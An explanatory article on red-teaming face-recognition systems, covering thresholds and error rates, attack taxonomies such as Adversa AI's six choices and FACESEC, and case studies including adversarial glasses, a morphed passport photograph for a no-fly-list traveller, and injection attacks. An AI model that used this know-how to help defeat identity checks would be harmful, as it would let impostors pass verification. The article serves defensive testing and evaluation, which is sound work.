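# Red teaming face recognition: how attacks are classified and compared

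## How face recognition works and why its attacks are hard to compare

Face recognition software compares face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to open accounts remotely, and border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports. Some people want to fool the software to pass as someone else, and others want to avoid being recognised. Owners and vendors therefore commission red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission, to learn which attacks work and which products withstand them.

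A red team can draw on a large and growing number of published attacks. Researchers tested most of these under conditions they chose themselves, so the reported results are rarely directly comparable. Comparing the attacks requires a taxonomy that classifies every attack along the same dimensions, such as the attacker's goal and knowledge.

### From camera to decision

A face-recognition system is a pipeline of steps from camera to decision. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) lists the steps as capture, detection and alignment, feature extraction and comparison, with quality control and attack detection as additional components.

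The camera first captures a photograph or short video. A quality check may reject a blurred or badly lit picture and ask for another. A face detector, usually a neural network, then finds the face and draws a box around it. In the alignment step, the software locates a few landmarks, commonly five points on the eyes, nose and mouth. It rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit at standard positions, and crops away the rest. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an accuracy gain from alignment of 98.87% to 99.63% for the network FaceNet, or about two thirds fewer errors.

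Many systems also run presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, to decide whether a real person is in front of the camera. PAD has its own error rates. APCER is the share of attacks it accepts, and BPCER is the share of real people it rejects.

The aligned crop goes into a recognition network, which outputs a list of numbers, typically several hundred, called an embedding, "template" or "feature vector". Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart. According to Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) in *SoK*, many operators, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license a trained network because training one is expensive.

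In the last step, the system compares the new embedding with one it stored at enrolment, when the person registered. The comparison yields a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Grother points out that the owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy.

Systems use this comparison for verification or identification. Verification is one-to-one and checks whether a face belongs to the owner of a particular phone or passport. Identification is one-to-many and searches a database for the person a face belongs to. Wenger and colleagues treat verification as identification with a database of one person.

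### Similarity, thresholds and two kinds of error

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| and |b| are their lengths. Recent systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the score is simply the sum of the products. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical embeddings score 1.

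Suppose for simplicity that an embedding has only three numbers, and that a user's enrolled photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The table compares that photograph with three new ones under two thresholds.

| New photograph | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.54 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same user, good light | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | match | match |
| Same user, bad light | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | no match (error) | match |
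| Stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | no match | match (error) |

The strict threshold rejects the real user in bad light, which is a false non-match. The lenient threshold accepts the stranger, which is a false match. A threshold of 0.42 would sort all three photographs correctly, but no threshold can do this for millions of people, because poor photographs of one person score no higher than good photographs of two people who look alike, with identical twins as the extreme case.

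The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts when there is no attack. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. For this reason, Grother, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), rejects any single percentage as a statement of accuracy and asks for both rates.

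In practice, a tester chooses the FMR first and then finds the threshold that produces it. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) follows the common procedure of scoring every pair of images and picking the threshold that leaves the desired share of pairs above it. Low FMRs require a great many pairs. To find thresholds for an FMR of one in a million, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, sampled 4,096 people with one photograph each. Such a sample gives about 8.4 million pairs, of which only about eight may score above the threshold, so they averaged over 1,000 samples to make the estimate more stable. The thresholds for four openly available networks were between 0.52 and 0.55.

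A threshold is meaningful only for the algorithm and population it was set for. Grother compares photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One 2025 algorithm gave them a score of 0.41, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave them 0.56, a failed match on its scale. Error rates at a fixed threshold also vary by population. At a threshold with a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000, another algorithm falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 about 1 in 24,000 times within one region of birth and about 1 in 1,600 times within another. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend an FNMR under 5%.

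An FMR that suits verification can be far too high for identification. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, searching a gallery of 12 million people, like one in Grother's talk, would return about 1,200 false matches on average, compared with about 12 at an FMR of 1 in a million. Operators of large databases therefore set very strict thresholds, or drop the threshold and have a human examine the highest-scoring candidates.

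### What attackers want and what they know

Dodging stops the system from recognising the attacker, and succeeds when the attacker's similarity to their own enrolled photograph falls below the threshold. Impersonation makes the system mistake the attacker for a chosen person, and succeeds when the attacker's similarity to that person's photograph reaches the threshold. Terms vary between authors. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation" and Grother calls it "evasion", but *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) uses "evasion" for any attack on a trained system, as opposed to one that contaminates its training data.

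An attack can succeed at impersonation and still fail at dodging. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, well above the thresholds that Kim and colleagues estimated. An attacker with that embedding would match both the victim and themselves. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that privacy tools designed for impersonation give only weak protection when tested on dodging.

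Attacks also differ in how they reach the system. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's images with false ones in the data stream.

An attacker taking either route may use an adversarial example, an input altered by optimisation to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker looks for a change δ to their image x that moves cos(f(x + δ), f(r)) across the threshold, where f is the recognition network and r is the reference photograph. Dodging requires moving the value below the threshold, and impersonation requires moving it above. The size of δ is limited so that the altered picture still looks ordinary to a human.

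How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the network. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can calculate which changes move the score. With black-box access, the attacker knows neither and can at most submit pictures and see the results. Grey-box access is in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. Slides by Vassilev of NIST list the same three levels, but definitions vary, and Kilany and Mahfouz count some partial knowledge as black-box.

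Black-box attacks vary widely in the access they need. Some need the target to return whole embeddings, some need a similarity score, and some send no queries. Among the black-box attacks that Kim and colleagues tabulate, the number of queries ranges from 100 to 300,000. A system that locks an account after a few failures would stop most of these attacks.

An attacker without inside knowledge can still use optimisation by working on a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses in place of the target. The attack then depends on transfer, its success against a model other than the one it was built on. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, transfer tends to be easier between models that share an architecture and differ only in training data. Researchers often measure transfer by leaving one model out. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, for example, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026)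 optimise on three of four standard networks, test on the fourth, and average over the four possible choices of test network.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It depends on what the tester counts as an attempt and as a success. Parlayıcı and colleagues, who study dodging, count a photograph as a success if the detector finds no face in it. This rule is reasonable for someone hiding from a search engine that indexes photographs, but it would be a poor one at a border gate, where an officer would step in if the system found no face.

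An ASR also needs a baseline, because some impostors get through without any attack. *Casting the Net!* uses the zero-effort impostor, who simply submits ordinary faces. The success rate of this impostor after Q tries is at most about Q × FMR. A hundred tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 give about 1%, whereas ten tries at an FMR of 1 in 100 give up to 10%. An attack with an ASR of 10% would be a serious finding in the first case, but in the second it would do no better than ordinary faces could.

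### Red-team exercises, benchmarks and certification

An accuracy benchmark measures how often algorithms err on a common set of images. NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation runs each developer's algorithm as a black box on photographs that the developer never sees, and reports its FNMR at a fixed FMR. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports a typical result, in which a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest FNMR on mugshots. Grother's slides note that NIST's benchmarks are not certification. A low FMR also doesn't show that an algorithm resists attack, because it counts only strangers who aren't trying to impersonate anyone. NIST gives this as one reason agencies may use a face only together with a physical device, such as a phone or security key.

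A certification test establishes whether a product meets set requirements. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, sets common procedures for two programmes, one for biometric sign-in components and one for remote face verification. It groups presentation attacks into levels, and a recent revision added deepfake video to levels A and B. Buyers can compare certified products because they all go through the same procedure, but attacks outside that procedure do not affect the certificate.

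MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, says a red team exposes a system's vulnerabilities to make it stronger. The team chooses attacks to suit the target and can switch to others when one fails. HITB's *Practical AI Red Teaming*, a conference talk on one such engagement, aimed to find out whether threats from academic papers exist in real products. Such work often stays private. For example, *Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, by philippe-753, describes a confidential black-box project at the company Advai on one of Britain's most widely deployed face-verification products. Public comparisons of attacks therefore have to rely mostly on academic papers, each with its own set-up.

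### Why two reports of 90% success may not be comparable

The table shows five attacks with reported success rates above 90%. The four impersonation results come from Kim and colleagues, who gathered three from earlier papers and obtained the fourth themselves. All four were measured on the same public collection of web photographs. The dodging result comes from Parlayıcı and colleagues, who used a different collection.

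| Goal | Access | Threshold of the target | ASR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | White-box | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 94.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| Impersonation | Black-box, target returns embeddings | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 95.2% | Kim and colleagues |
| Impersonation | Black-box, target returns scores, 4,000 queries | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 96.3% | Kim and colleagues |
| Impersonation | Black-box, target returns scores, 100 queries | Amazon Rekognition, confidence 99 of 100 | 92.8% | Kim and colleagues |
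| Dodging | Surrogate models only, no queries | FMR of 1 in 100 | 92.9% | Parlayıcı and colleagues |

The fourth attack has the lowest success rate of the five, but it is probably the most worrying for the owner of a commercial service. It needs no inside knowledge and few queries, and it works at the confidence level that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The white-box attack matters only if the target's network is public or has leaked.

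Changing only the confidence threshold can greatly change an attack's success rate. Kim and colleagues reran an older attack on Amazon's face-comparison service. It succeeded 21.1% of the time at the default threshold of 80, 9.3% at 90 and 0.3% at 99. No single correction factor would work for all attacks, because their own attack fell only from 99.9% to 92.8% over the same range. The service itself can also change between tests. The older attack's inventors had reported success rates of 27.0% and 13.9% at thresholds of 80 and 90, and Kim and colleagues suspect that Amazon had updated its model in the meantime.

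Parlayıcı and colleagues found similar problems in research on dodging and impersonation for privacy. They examined the evaluations of thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026. Ten used the same four thresholds, and nine of those ten had copied them. The thresholds have a nominal FMR of 1%, but they accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of different-person pairs when the tester feeds the network whole photographs instead of aligned crops, as several of these papers did. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder. Setting thresholds to a matched FMR removes this distortion, though others remain. Two of the papers report results for the same method, dataset and nominal thresholds that differ by up to 23.7 percentage points on one network.

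An attack's success rate also depends on the setting in which it is tested. Parlayıcı and colleagues first scored image files as whole photographs, then passed the same files, unchanged, through the detection and alignment steps of a real pipeline. The success rate of a standard dodging attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, while that of the attack in the table's last row fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. Both attacks altered the image files directly, and the tests involved no printing or camera.

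### Three ways to classify attacks

A taxonomy records these differences. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) lists five either-or dimensions: white-box or black-box, during training or during use, digital or physical, targeted or untargeted, and conspicuous or inconspicuous. These give 32 combinations, not counting differences in threshold or query budget. No red team can test everything, so the choice of dimensions determines which attacks it treats as alike. There are three main proposals for which dimensions to use.

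One way to classify attacks is by attacker. NIST (2025) does this for machine learning in general, with a taxonomy that includes the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Another way is by point of entry. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) sorts attacks into five groups by target: the input, the stored templates, the model, the hardware, and transmission and storage. Wenger and colleagues likewise sort tools against face recognition by the pipeline stage each one disrupts.

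The remaining proposal is to classify attacks by effort, meaning the skill, time and money they take. One reason to do so is that some of the most severe threats don't require much technical sophistication, as Maple and colleagues found in their review of 233 papers. A printed photo takes a picture of the victim and a good printer, while a convincing wax mask takes an artist.

The proposals can classify the same two attacks differently. For example, one attacker might hold a stolen photo up to a phone, while another wears printed glasses with a pattern computed using full knowledge of the network. Both attacks enter through the camera, so a taxonomy by point of entry groups them together. A taxonomy by attacker separates them because only the glasses require knowledge of the model. A ranking by effort lists the photo as the easier attack, since almost anyone could try it.

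## How a red-team engagement is run, and the taxonomy one team built

A red team usually has a practical question to answer, and a taxonomy helps it decide which attacks to try. Alex Polyakov describes an engagement for which the team built its own taxonomy in *AI Red Teaming*, his slides for a talk at the Hack In The Box security conference in August 2021. Polyakov founded Adversa AI, an Israeli company that attacks AI systems on behalf of clients. The client, a provider of physical security, was worried about attacks on face recognition and wanted to find the most reliable combination of hardware and software. The team had to test real products against physical attacks, which a person can carry out in front of a camera.

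The team couldn't answer the client's question from published research. It knew of more than 100 papers on face recognition, but found no practical live demonstration or code for a physical attack. According to Adversa AI's *Testing Facial recognition system security at Secure360* (2021), even someone who had read all the papers would not understand how real systems fare. The team therefore drew up a taxonomy to test properly.

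### Six choices that define a test

Polyakov sets out the taxonomy as six choices. The table applies them to an example in which a person wears printed glasses to make the camera at an office door misidentify the wearer as an employee.

| Choice | Options | Glasses at the office door |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Confidence reduction, misclassification, targeted misclassification | Targeted misclassification |
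| Form | Glasses, lenses, mask, hat, moustache, band-aid and others | Glasses |
| Actor | White-box, grey-box, black-box | Black-box |
| Conditions | Digital, physical, dynamic physical | Dynamic physical |
| Method | Five named algorithms and hundreds of others | Optimisation over many simulated views |
| Success criteria | Success rate, imperceptibility, transferability | All three |

Misclassification, meaning any wrong answer, corresponds to dodging, and targeted misclassification corresponds to impersonation. Confidence reduction lowers the system's score without changing its decision. Suppose a door opens at a similarity score of 0.54 or higher. An attack that lowers a real employee's score from 0.80 to 0.60 doesn't lock the employee out, so it would count as a failure in an ordinary success rate. But it cuts the margin from 0.26 to 0.06, so a slightly worse photograph could then lock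 the employee out.

The form is the object that carries the attack. All the examples on the slides are things people can wear or stick on their faces.

The actor is the attacker, classified by their access. A white-box attacker has some access to the model, a grey-box attacker has some access to its programming interface (API), and a black-box attacker has some access to the device. Many papers define these labels differently. An attacker who queries a service for similarity scores is black-box under Kim and colleagues' definition but grey-box under Polyakov's. The person at the office door can only stand in front of the camera, so they are black-box under both.

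The conditions become harder in steps. A digital attack has to work after processing such as compression. A physical attack also has to work after printing, which can change its size and colours. A dynamic physical attack has to keep working while the object moves and turns in front of the camera, as it does when someone walks up to a door. Light, distance, camera resolution and colour rendering also vary between sites.

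The method is the algorithm that computes the pattern on the glasses. One of the five that Polyakov names, expectation over transformation, suits the office door because it optimises the average result over many simulated views. It looks for the change δ that makes the mean of

cos(f(t(x + δ)), f(r))

as large as possible, where t is a random change of angle, size or light and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the first section. A pattern that scores very well from one angle and badly from all others will lose to a pattern that scores fairly well from most of them.

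The success criteria, which determine what the testers record, include the success rate, imperceptibility (how hard it is for humans to notice the attack) and transferability. Polyakov defines transferability as stability when the environment changes, while most papers use the word for success against another model. The engagement required both kinds, because the team could not see inside the products and had to attack them in real surroundings. The criteria can conflict, since a bold pattern may be easier for a camera to pick up but also easier for a guard to notice. Researchers disagree about how much imperceptibility matters.

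A cell, or type of test, combines one option from each of the other five choices. The options on the slides give 3 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 810 cells, not counting the unnamed forms and methods. The client's question narrows these down. If the team considers only black-box attacks under dynamic physical conditions, 90 cells remain. Trying each one once for every combination of four products, three distances and three kinds of light would still take 3,240 trials.

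Another set of Adversa conference slides from 2021, Neelou and Polyakov's *The History of Adversarial AI*, replaces the success criteria with constraints (the attacker's time, computing power and data) and keeps the other five choices. Academic researchers classify attacks in similar ways. *FACESEC*, for example, distinguishes them by goal, knowledge, capability and type of alteration.

### What the team found

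The physical attacks fooled the systems, and glasses had the highest misclassification rate of any form. Glasses even worked "Man to Woman", which suggests that the wearer doesn't have to resemble the target. The team could have optimised the attacks further, but that was outside the engagement's scope. According to HITB, the team used several cameras and algorithms.

The slides contain no success rates, numbers of trials, thresholds or names of the products tested, so an outsider can't check the ranking. Suppose that glasses worked in 8 of 10 trials and masks in 6 of 10. If the two were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 63% of the time. With 800 and 600 successes in 1,000 trials each, glasses would almost certainly be the more effective attack. The client wanted to know which product was most reliable, but the slides rank only the attacks, presumably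 because the client had paid for the answer about products.

Neelou and Polyakov describe what appears to be the same case, but their client is a smart-home systems provider, and their best results come from glasses and bandanas. Adversa may have reported one engagement in two ways or run two similar ones.

Adversa also sells such tests, so it benefits when they find weaknesses. Biometric Update's *Black box ploy to fool face biometrics announced by AI security firm* describes it as a company "whose business model is convincing the AI industry of its vulnerability". In June 2021, Adversa AI's *Face Recognition Attack Demo* showed an altered photograph of a man whom PimEyes, a face search engine, mistook for Elon Musk. The company used the same page to seek early customers for its testing technology.

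One photograph can prove that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* describes a more recent demonstration with the same limitation. A recognition system misidentified the security specialist Jake Moore as Tom Cruise, while the camera images looked normal to human operators.

Publishing the counts lets readers calculate an attack success rate and see who the attacks were tested on. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, thought of 120 ways to dodge face recognition and tested 50 of them in a laboratory, where 19 (38%) worked. They then made seven disguises, which they first tried on a small, homogeneous group of 14 white participants as they walked.

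### How the team compared defences

Polyakov compares three kinds of defence. Changing the training, for instance by showing the network attacked pictures with the correct labels, is expensive, and attackers can get round it. Changing the model, such as its layers, may make it less accurate. Changing the input, for instance by compressing every picture before recognition, is "good but complicated and task-specific". The slides contain no measurements to support these judgements.

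Input changes may be a weaker defence than they appear. Compression removes fine detail, including parts of an attack pattern, but Polyakov expects a physical attack to survive compression, among other conditions. If the attacker allows for compression when computing the pattern, the attack may lose little of its effect.

Other defences face the same difficulty. Polyakov contrasts these attacks with SQL injection, an old database attack that programmers know how to prevent. If an owner patches a face recognition system against one pair of adversarial glasses, an attacker can design another. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get round it. The slides recommend starting from the threat model, testing combinations of defences and accepting trade-offs, but they don't mention the much simpler measure of asking people to take off their glasses.

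### From scope to retest

Other organisations have described comparable exercises. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face-identification service. *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes six months of research on passport photographs at the security company McAfee, where Jesse Chick was an intern.

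The third organisation is Advai, whose work appears in two accounts. *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, an Advai case study published on the British government's website, concerns an unnamed product. The confidential project that philippe-753 describes may or may not be the same job.

| Account | What the team altered | Access | Where the final trial took place | Published result |
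|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyakov | Glasses and other worn items | Device | Real products and cameras | Glasses best, no rates |
| MITRE ATLAS | Printed patch | Account and API | Commercial service | Success, no rate |
| Chick | Passport photograph | Open-source copy of the model | Home-made stand-in for a passport scanner | Success in a filmed demonstration |
| philippe-753 | Face image | User-facing APIs | Commercial platforms | Success, no rate |

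Together, these accounts suggest that a team usually sets the scope, defines the threat model, chooses cells, rehearses on surrogate models, runs a live trial, reports the results and then retests. None of them covers a whole engagement.

The scope is what the owner and the team agree to test. Citadelo's *Putting Innovatrics to the Test* (2026) describes its scope in more detail than most reports do. One of Innovatrics's customers wanted independent proof that the company's identity-verification software could withstand injection attacks, so Innovatrics hired the security firm Citadelo for a 16-day test. The testers concentrated on the Android version and its communication with the server, and looked only briefly at the iPhone version. They had the public documentation, the ordinary app and the public API, but no source code. Because the test was about injection attacks, readers can conclude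 little from it about other attacks, such as printed glasses.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. Chick imagines an attacker who is on a no-fly list and has never submitted a passport photograph, working with an accomplice who can travel freely. The accomplice applies for a passport with a computer-generated picture. To an official, the picture looks like the accomplice, but its embedding lies close to the attacker's. At the airport, the system matches the attacker's live face to the stored picture, and the attacker boards the plane as the accomplice.

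This attack doesn't fit Polyakov's list of forms, because it is in the reference photograph and the attacker wears nothing unusual. A red team that worked only from the list would miss it, even if it tried every kind of glasses and hat.

The team can then choose cells, which often requires a closer look at the system under test. MITRE's team obtained a valid account with the service and queried it to find out which people it could identify. A targeted attack makes sense only if the system can identify the targeted person. Citadelo chose Android because its openness gave the testers more access to the app's inner workings. Starting with the easier platform is sensible when time is short, but the iPhone version could have its own weaknesses.

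The team can develop an attack on a surrogate model to avoid repeatedly querying the target. MITRE ATLAS divides MITRE's exercise into ten steps. The team collected public data and trained a surrogate on it before computing the pattern in the seventh step. Advai's team used open-source surrogates, and its strongest attacks still worked on commercial systems, according to philippe-753.

The McAfee researchers tested their attacks only on surrogate models. Google's network FaceNet is proprietary, so they used an open-source reproduction. They call some of this work grey-box, although they had full access to the model they attacked. The reproduction was about 95% accurate in their own tests, compared with a published 99.63% for FaceNet. If the two tests were equally hard, the reproduction made more than ten times as many errors. An attack that works on it might well fail against a better network.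 Chick leaves black-box attacks on real passport systems to future work.

A live trial uses the real product or the closest substitute available. MITRE's team printed its pattern and placed it in the physical environment, and the service then identified the face as the chosen person's. According to the older *Case Studies Page*, the team included the pattern in the input stream through the service's API, which suggests that the pictures came from the team's own camera. If so, the trial covered printing and photography but not an installed product's camera.

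The McAfee team used an ordinary camera in place of a passport scanner, but included useful controls. With a real photograph of the attacker as the reference, the system accepted the attacker and rejected a bystander. With a real photograph of the accomplice, it rejected both. When the team used the fake photograph of the accomplice, the system accepted the attacker and still rejected the bystander. Without the bystander, viewers couldn't have told whether the fake matched the attacker in particular or almost anyone.

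The researchers tested the attack with only one attacker and one accomplice, after training it on 1,500 images of each. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with other pairs. Chick also expects a human would probably notice the difference between the attacker and the accomplice.

Two recent trials of injection attacks had opposite outcomes. iProov (2025), an identity-check vendor, announced that its in-house red team had used live deepfake video to get past the liveness check of an unnamed financial app. Citadelo tried three kinds of injection against Innovatrics, and all failed, even though the testers had bypassed some of the app's defences and could change its memory. In one case, the software detected the substituted video and flagged the session as tampered with.

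Neither company gives the number of attempts. The number matters for failures as well as successes, because an attack that works almost one time in ten has about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

After the trial, the team reports to readers with different needs. Advai rated the products against each other to help buyers without technical knowledge choose one. For the developers, it identified features that caused the model to make errors, found biases related to beards, glasses and sex, and recommended more varied training data. A report can also link each step of an attack to a countermeasure. For the queries that revealed which people the service could recognize, MITRE ATLAS suggests showing fewer results, giving less precise scores and limiting the number of queries.

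The public usually sees much less than the client. For example, philippe-753 mentions the strongest attacks without saying how many weaker ones failed. Commercial interests also affect what companies publish. iProov sells an alternative to the kind of liveness check that its team defeated, while Innovatrics needed to reassure a customer. Both results may be correct, but neither company would have had much reason to publicise the opposite result.

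A retest checks whether a fix works and whether new attacks have made the old results obsolete. Advai warns that its attacks may not cover every real-world scenario and that owners may have to re-evaluate their systems continuously. Citadelo recommends testing throughout a product's development instead of once at launch. None of these accounts includes a second test of a product after a fix.

AI agents may make frequent retests cheaper. In *We give AI a simple job* (2026), the identity-verification company Didit describes using them to attack its own checks in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

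## Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and means

In Adversa AI's engagement, glasses fooled the systems more often than any other item, but the slides don't include a reason. Glasses may cover a more informative part of the face than a hat does, or the team may have spent longer optimising them. To separate explanations like these, machine-learning researchers change one property of the attacker, hold the rest fixed, and measure the change in success rate.

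Suppose one team knows the target network and succeeds 90% of the time with glasses, while another team knows nothing about it and succeeds 30% of the time with a mask. The gap could come from the item, the knowledge or both. Testing each item at the other level of knowledge can separate the two effects. If glasses succeed 20% of the time without knowledge of the network, and masks succeed 95% of the time with it, then the mask works better at both levels of knowledge, even though the first two results favored the glasses.

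A taxonomy by attacker lists the properties to hold fixed when comparing attacks. It can also produce results that a system's owner can act on. For example, if attackers gain a lot from knowing a network's architecture and little from knowing its training photographs, the owner should worry more about using a well-known architecture than about the photographs leaking.

### The four properties in FACESEC

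For face recognition, this approach goes back to *FACESEC*, a framework that Liang Tong and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis and NEC Laboratories America published in 2021. Earlier tests mostly assumed that the attacker knew either everything about the system or nothing. Such tests give a worst case and a best case for the owner, but they don't show which leaked component does the damage. FACESEC instead defines

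Robustness = Evaluate(S, ⟨P, K, G, C⟩),

where S is the system under attack and the four letters in brackets describe the attacker. They cover much of the same ground as Polyakov's six choices.

| Letter | Property | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| P (perturbation) | What the attacker alters | Whole image, glasses frame, stickers, face mask |
| K (knowledge) | What the attacker knows about the system | Nothing, training set, architecture, both |
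| G (goal) | What the attacker wants | Dodging, impersonation |
| C (capability) | How many faces one alteration has to serve | One, or a batch of 5, 10 or 20 |

The whole-image attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that changes every pixel slightly. In these tests, it changes each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The other three attacks can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. The stickers go on the cheeks and forehead and cover about 20% of the image. The mask has a coarse grid of 128 colours because cloth can't hold fine printed detail.

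An attacker who lacks full knowledge builds a surrogate model from what they know. They train the same kind of network on other photographs if they know the architecture, or other kinds of network on the same photographs if they know the training set.

The attacker's optimisation problem depends on the goal and the type of system. A closed-set system can recognise only the people it was trained on, so it works like a classifier with one class per person. An open-set system compares embeddings, so it can also handle people who weren't in its training data. Most of the systems in the first section are open-set.

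| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | maximise ℓ(S(x + Mδ), y) | minimise ℓ(S(x + Mδ), yₜ) |
| Open-set | maximise d(S(x + Mδ), S(x\*)) | minimise d(S(x + Mδ), S(xₜ\*)) |

In all four problems, δ is again the change to the attacker's photograph x, with the size limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. M is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to certain pixels, such as those of a glasses frame. For the whole-image attack, M is all ones and ε is small.

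In the closed-set problems, y is the attacker's own identity and yₜ is the target's. The loss ℓ for an identity is large when the system gives that identity a low probability. If the system gives the attacker's identity a probability of 90%, the loss for y is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 1%, it is about 4.6. A dodging attacker tries to raise the loss for y, and an impersonator tries to lower the loss for yₜ.

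In the open-set problems, x\* is a stored photograph of the attacker, xₜ\* is one of the target, and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. With a similarity threshold of 0.54, dodging succeeds when d is above 0.46, and impersonation when it is 0.46 or lower.

An alteration that has to serve a whole batch of N faces needs a different formula. For closed-set dodging, the attacker solves

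max over δ of min over i of ℓ(S(xᵢ + Mδ), yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

The minimum identifies the face on which the alteration currently works worst, and the attacker improves the alteration for that face first. Tong and colleagues consider this attacker weaker because they can't make a separate design for each face. A system's owner might consider them stronger, since an attacker with a single working design can hand out copies.

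### What changed when one property changed

Tong and colleagues tested five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. For the closed-set tests, they trained each network to recognise 100 people and then attacked one new photograph of each person. The table gives dodging success rates for two of these networks, grouped by what the attacker knew.

| Target | Attack | Nothing | Training set | Architecture | Both |
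|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | PGD | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FaceNet | Glasses | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| FaceNet | Stickers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| FaceNet | Mask | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace50 | PGD | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| ArcFace50 | Glasses | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| ArcFace50 | Stickers | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| ArcFace50 | Mask | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

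Knowing the network's architecture helped the attacker more than knowing its training set in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and attack. Compared with knowing nothing, knowing the architecture raised the success rate by 34 percentage points on average, while knowing the training set raised it by 3.5. The difference was largest for sticker attacks on FaceNet, which succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training set.

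Changing only the goal also had a large effect. With no knowledge of ArcFace18, PGD succeeded at dodging 87% of the time and at impersonation 18% of the time. Without knowledge of the network under attack, glasses, stickers and masks never succeeded at impersonation more than 2% of the time on any of the five networks. Part of the gap between dodging and impersonation is inherent, because a dodger can pass for any of 99 other people, while an impersonator has to pass for one specific person.

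When a single design had to work for 20 faces, masks still had dodging success rates of 0.56 to 0.91, apparently with the attacker having full knowledge of the network. The rates for glasses fell to between 0.02 and 0.23 on four of the networks, but still reached 0.62 on FaceNet. However, there were 100 test photographs, so batches of 20 gave only five masks per network. The published mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are also identical at all four batch sizes, which may be a copying error.

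The team used the same approach to test a defence called DOA, which retrains a network on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. Earlier work had found that DOA protected VGGFace well against glasses. After retraining, VGGFace still recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers, but masks fooled it easily. By contrast, retraining FaceNet cut the success rate of masks from 1.00 to 0.24, while glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks. A vendor's claim that a product is "robust" is therefore of little use unless the vendor specifies which attacks it is robust against.

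### Where FACESEC changes two things at once

The finding about architecture is the best known of these results, but the comparison behind it is flawed because the two attackers differ in method as well as knowledge. The attacker who knows nothing uses an ensemble of four surrogates with different architectures, since a pattern that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. The attacker who knows the architecture uses a single surrogate.

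This may explain why PGD against ArcFace50 drops from 0.87 to 0.81 in the table when the attacker learns the architecture. The drop is odd because an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so learning more can't make the best available attack worse. The loss of the ensemble could account for the drop, but so could chance, since the difference is only six photographs. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

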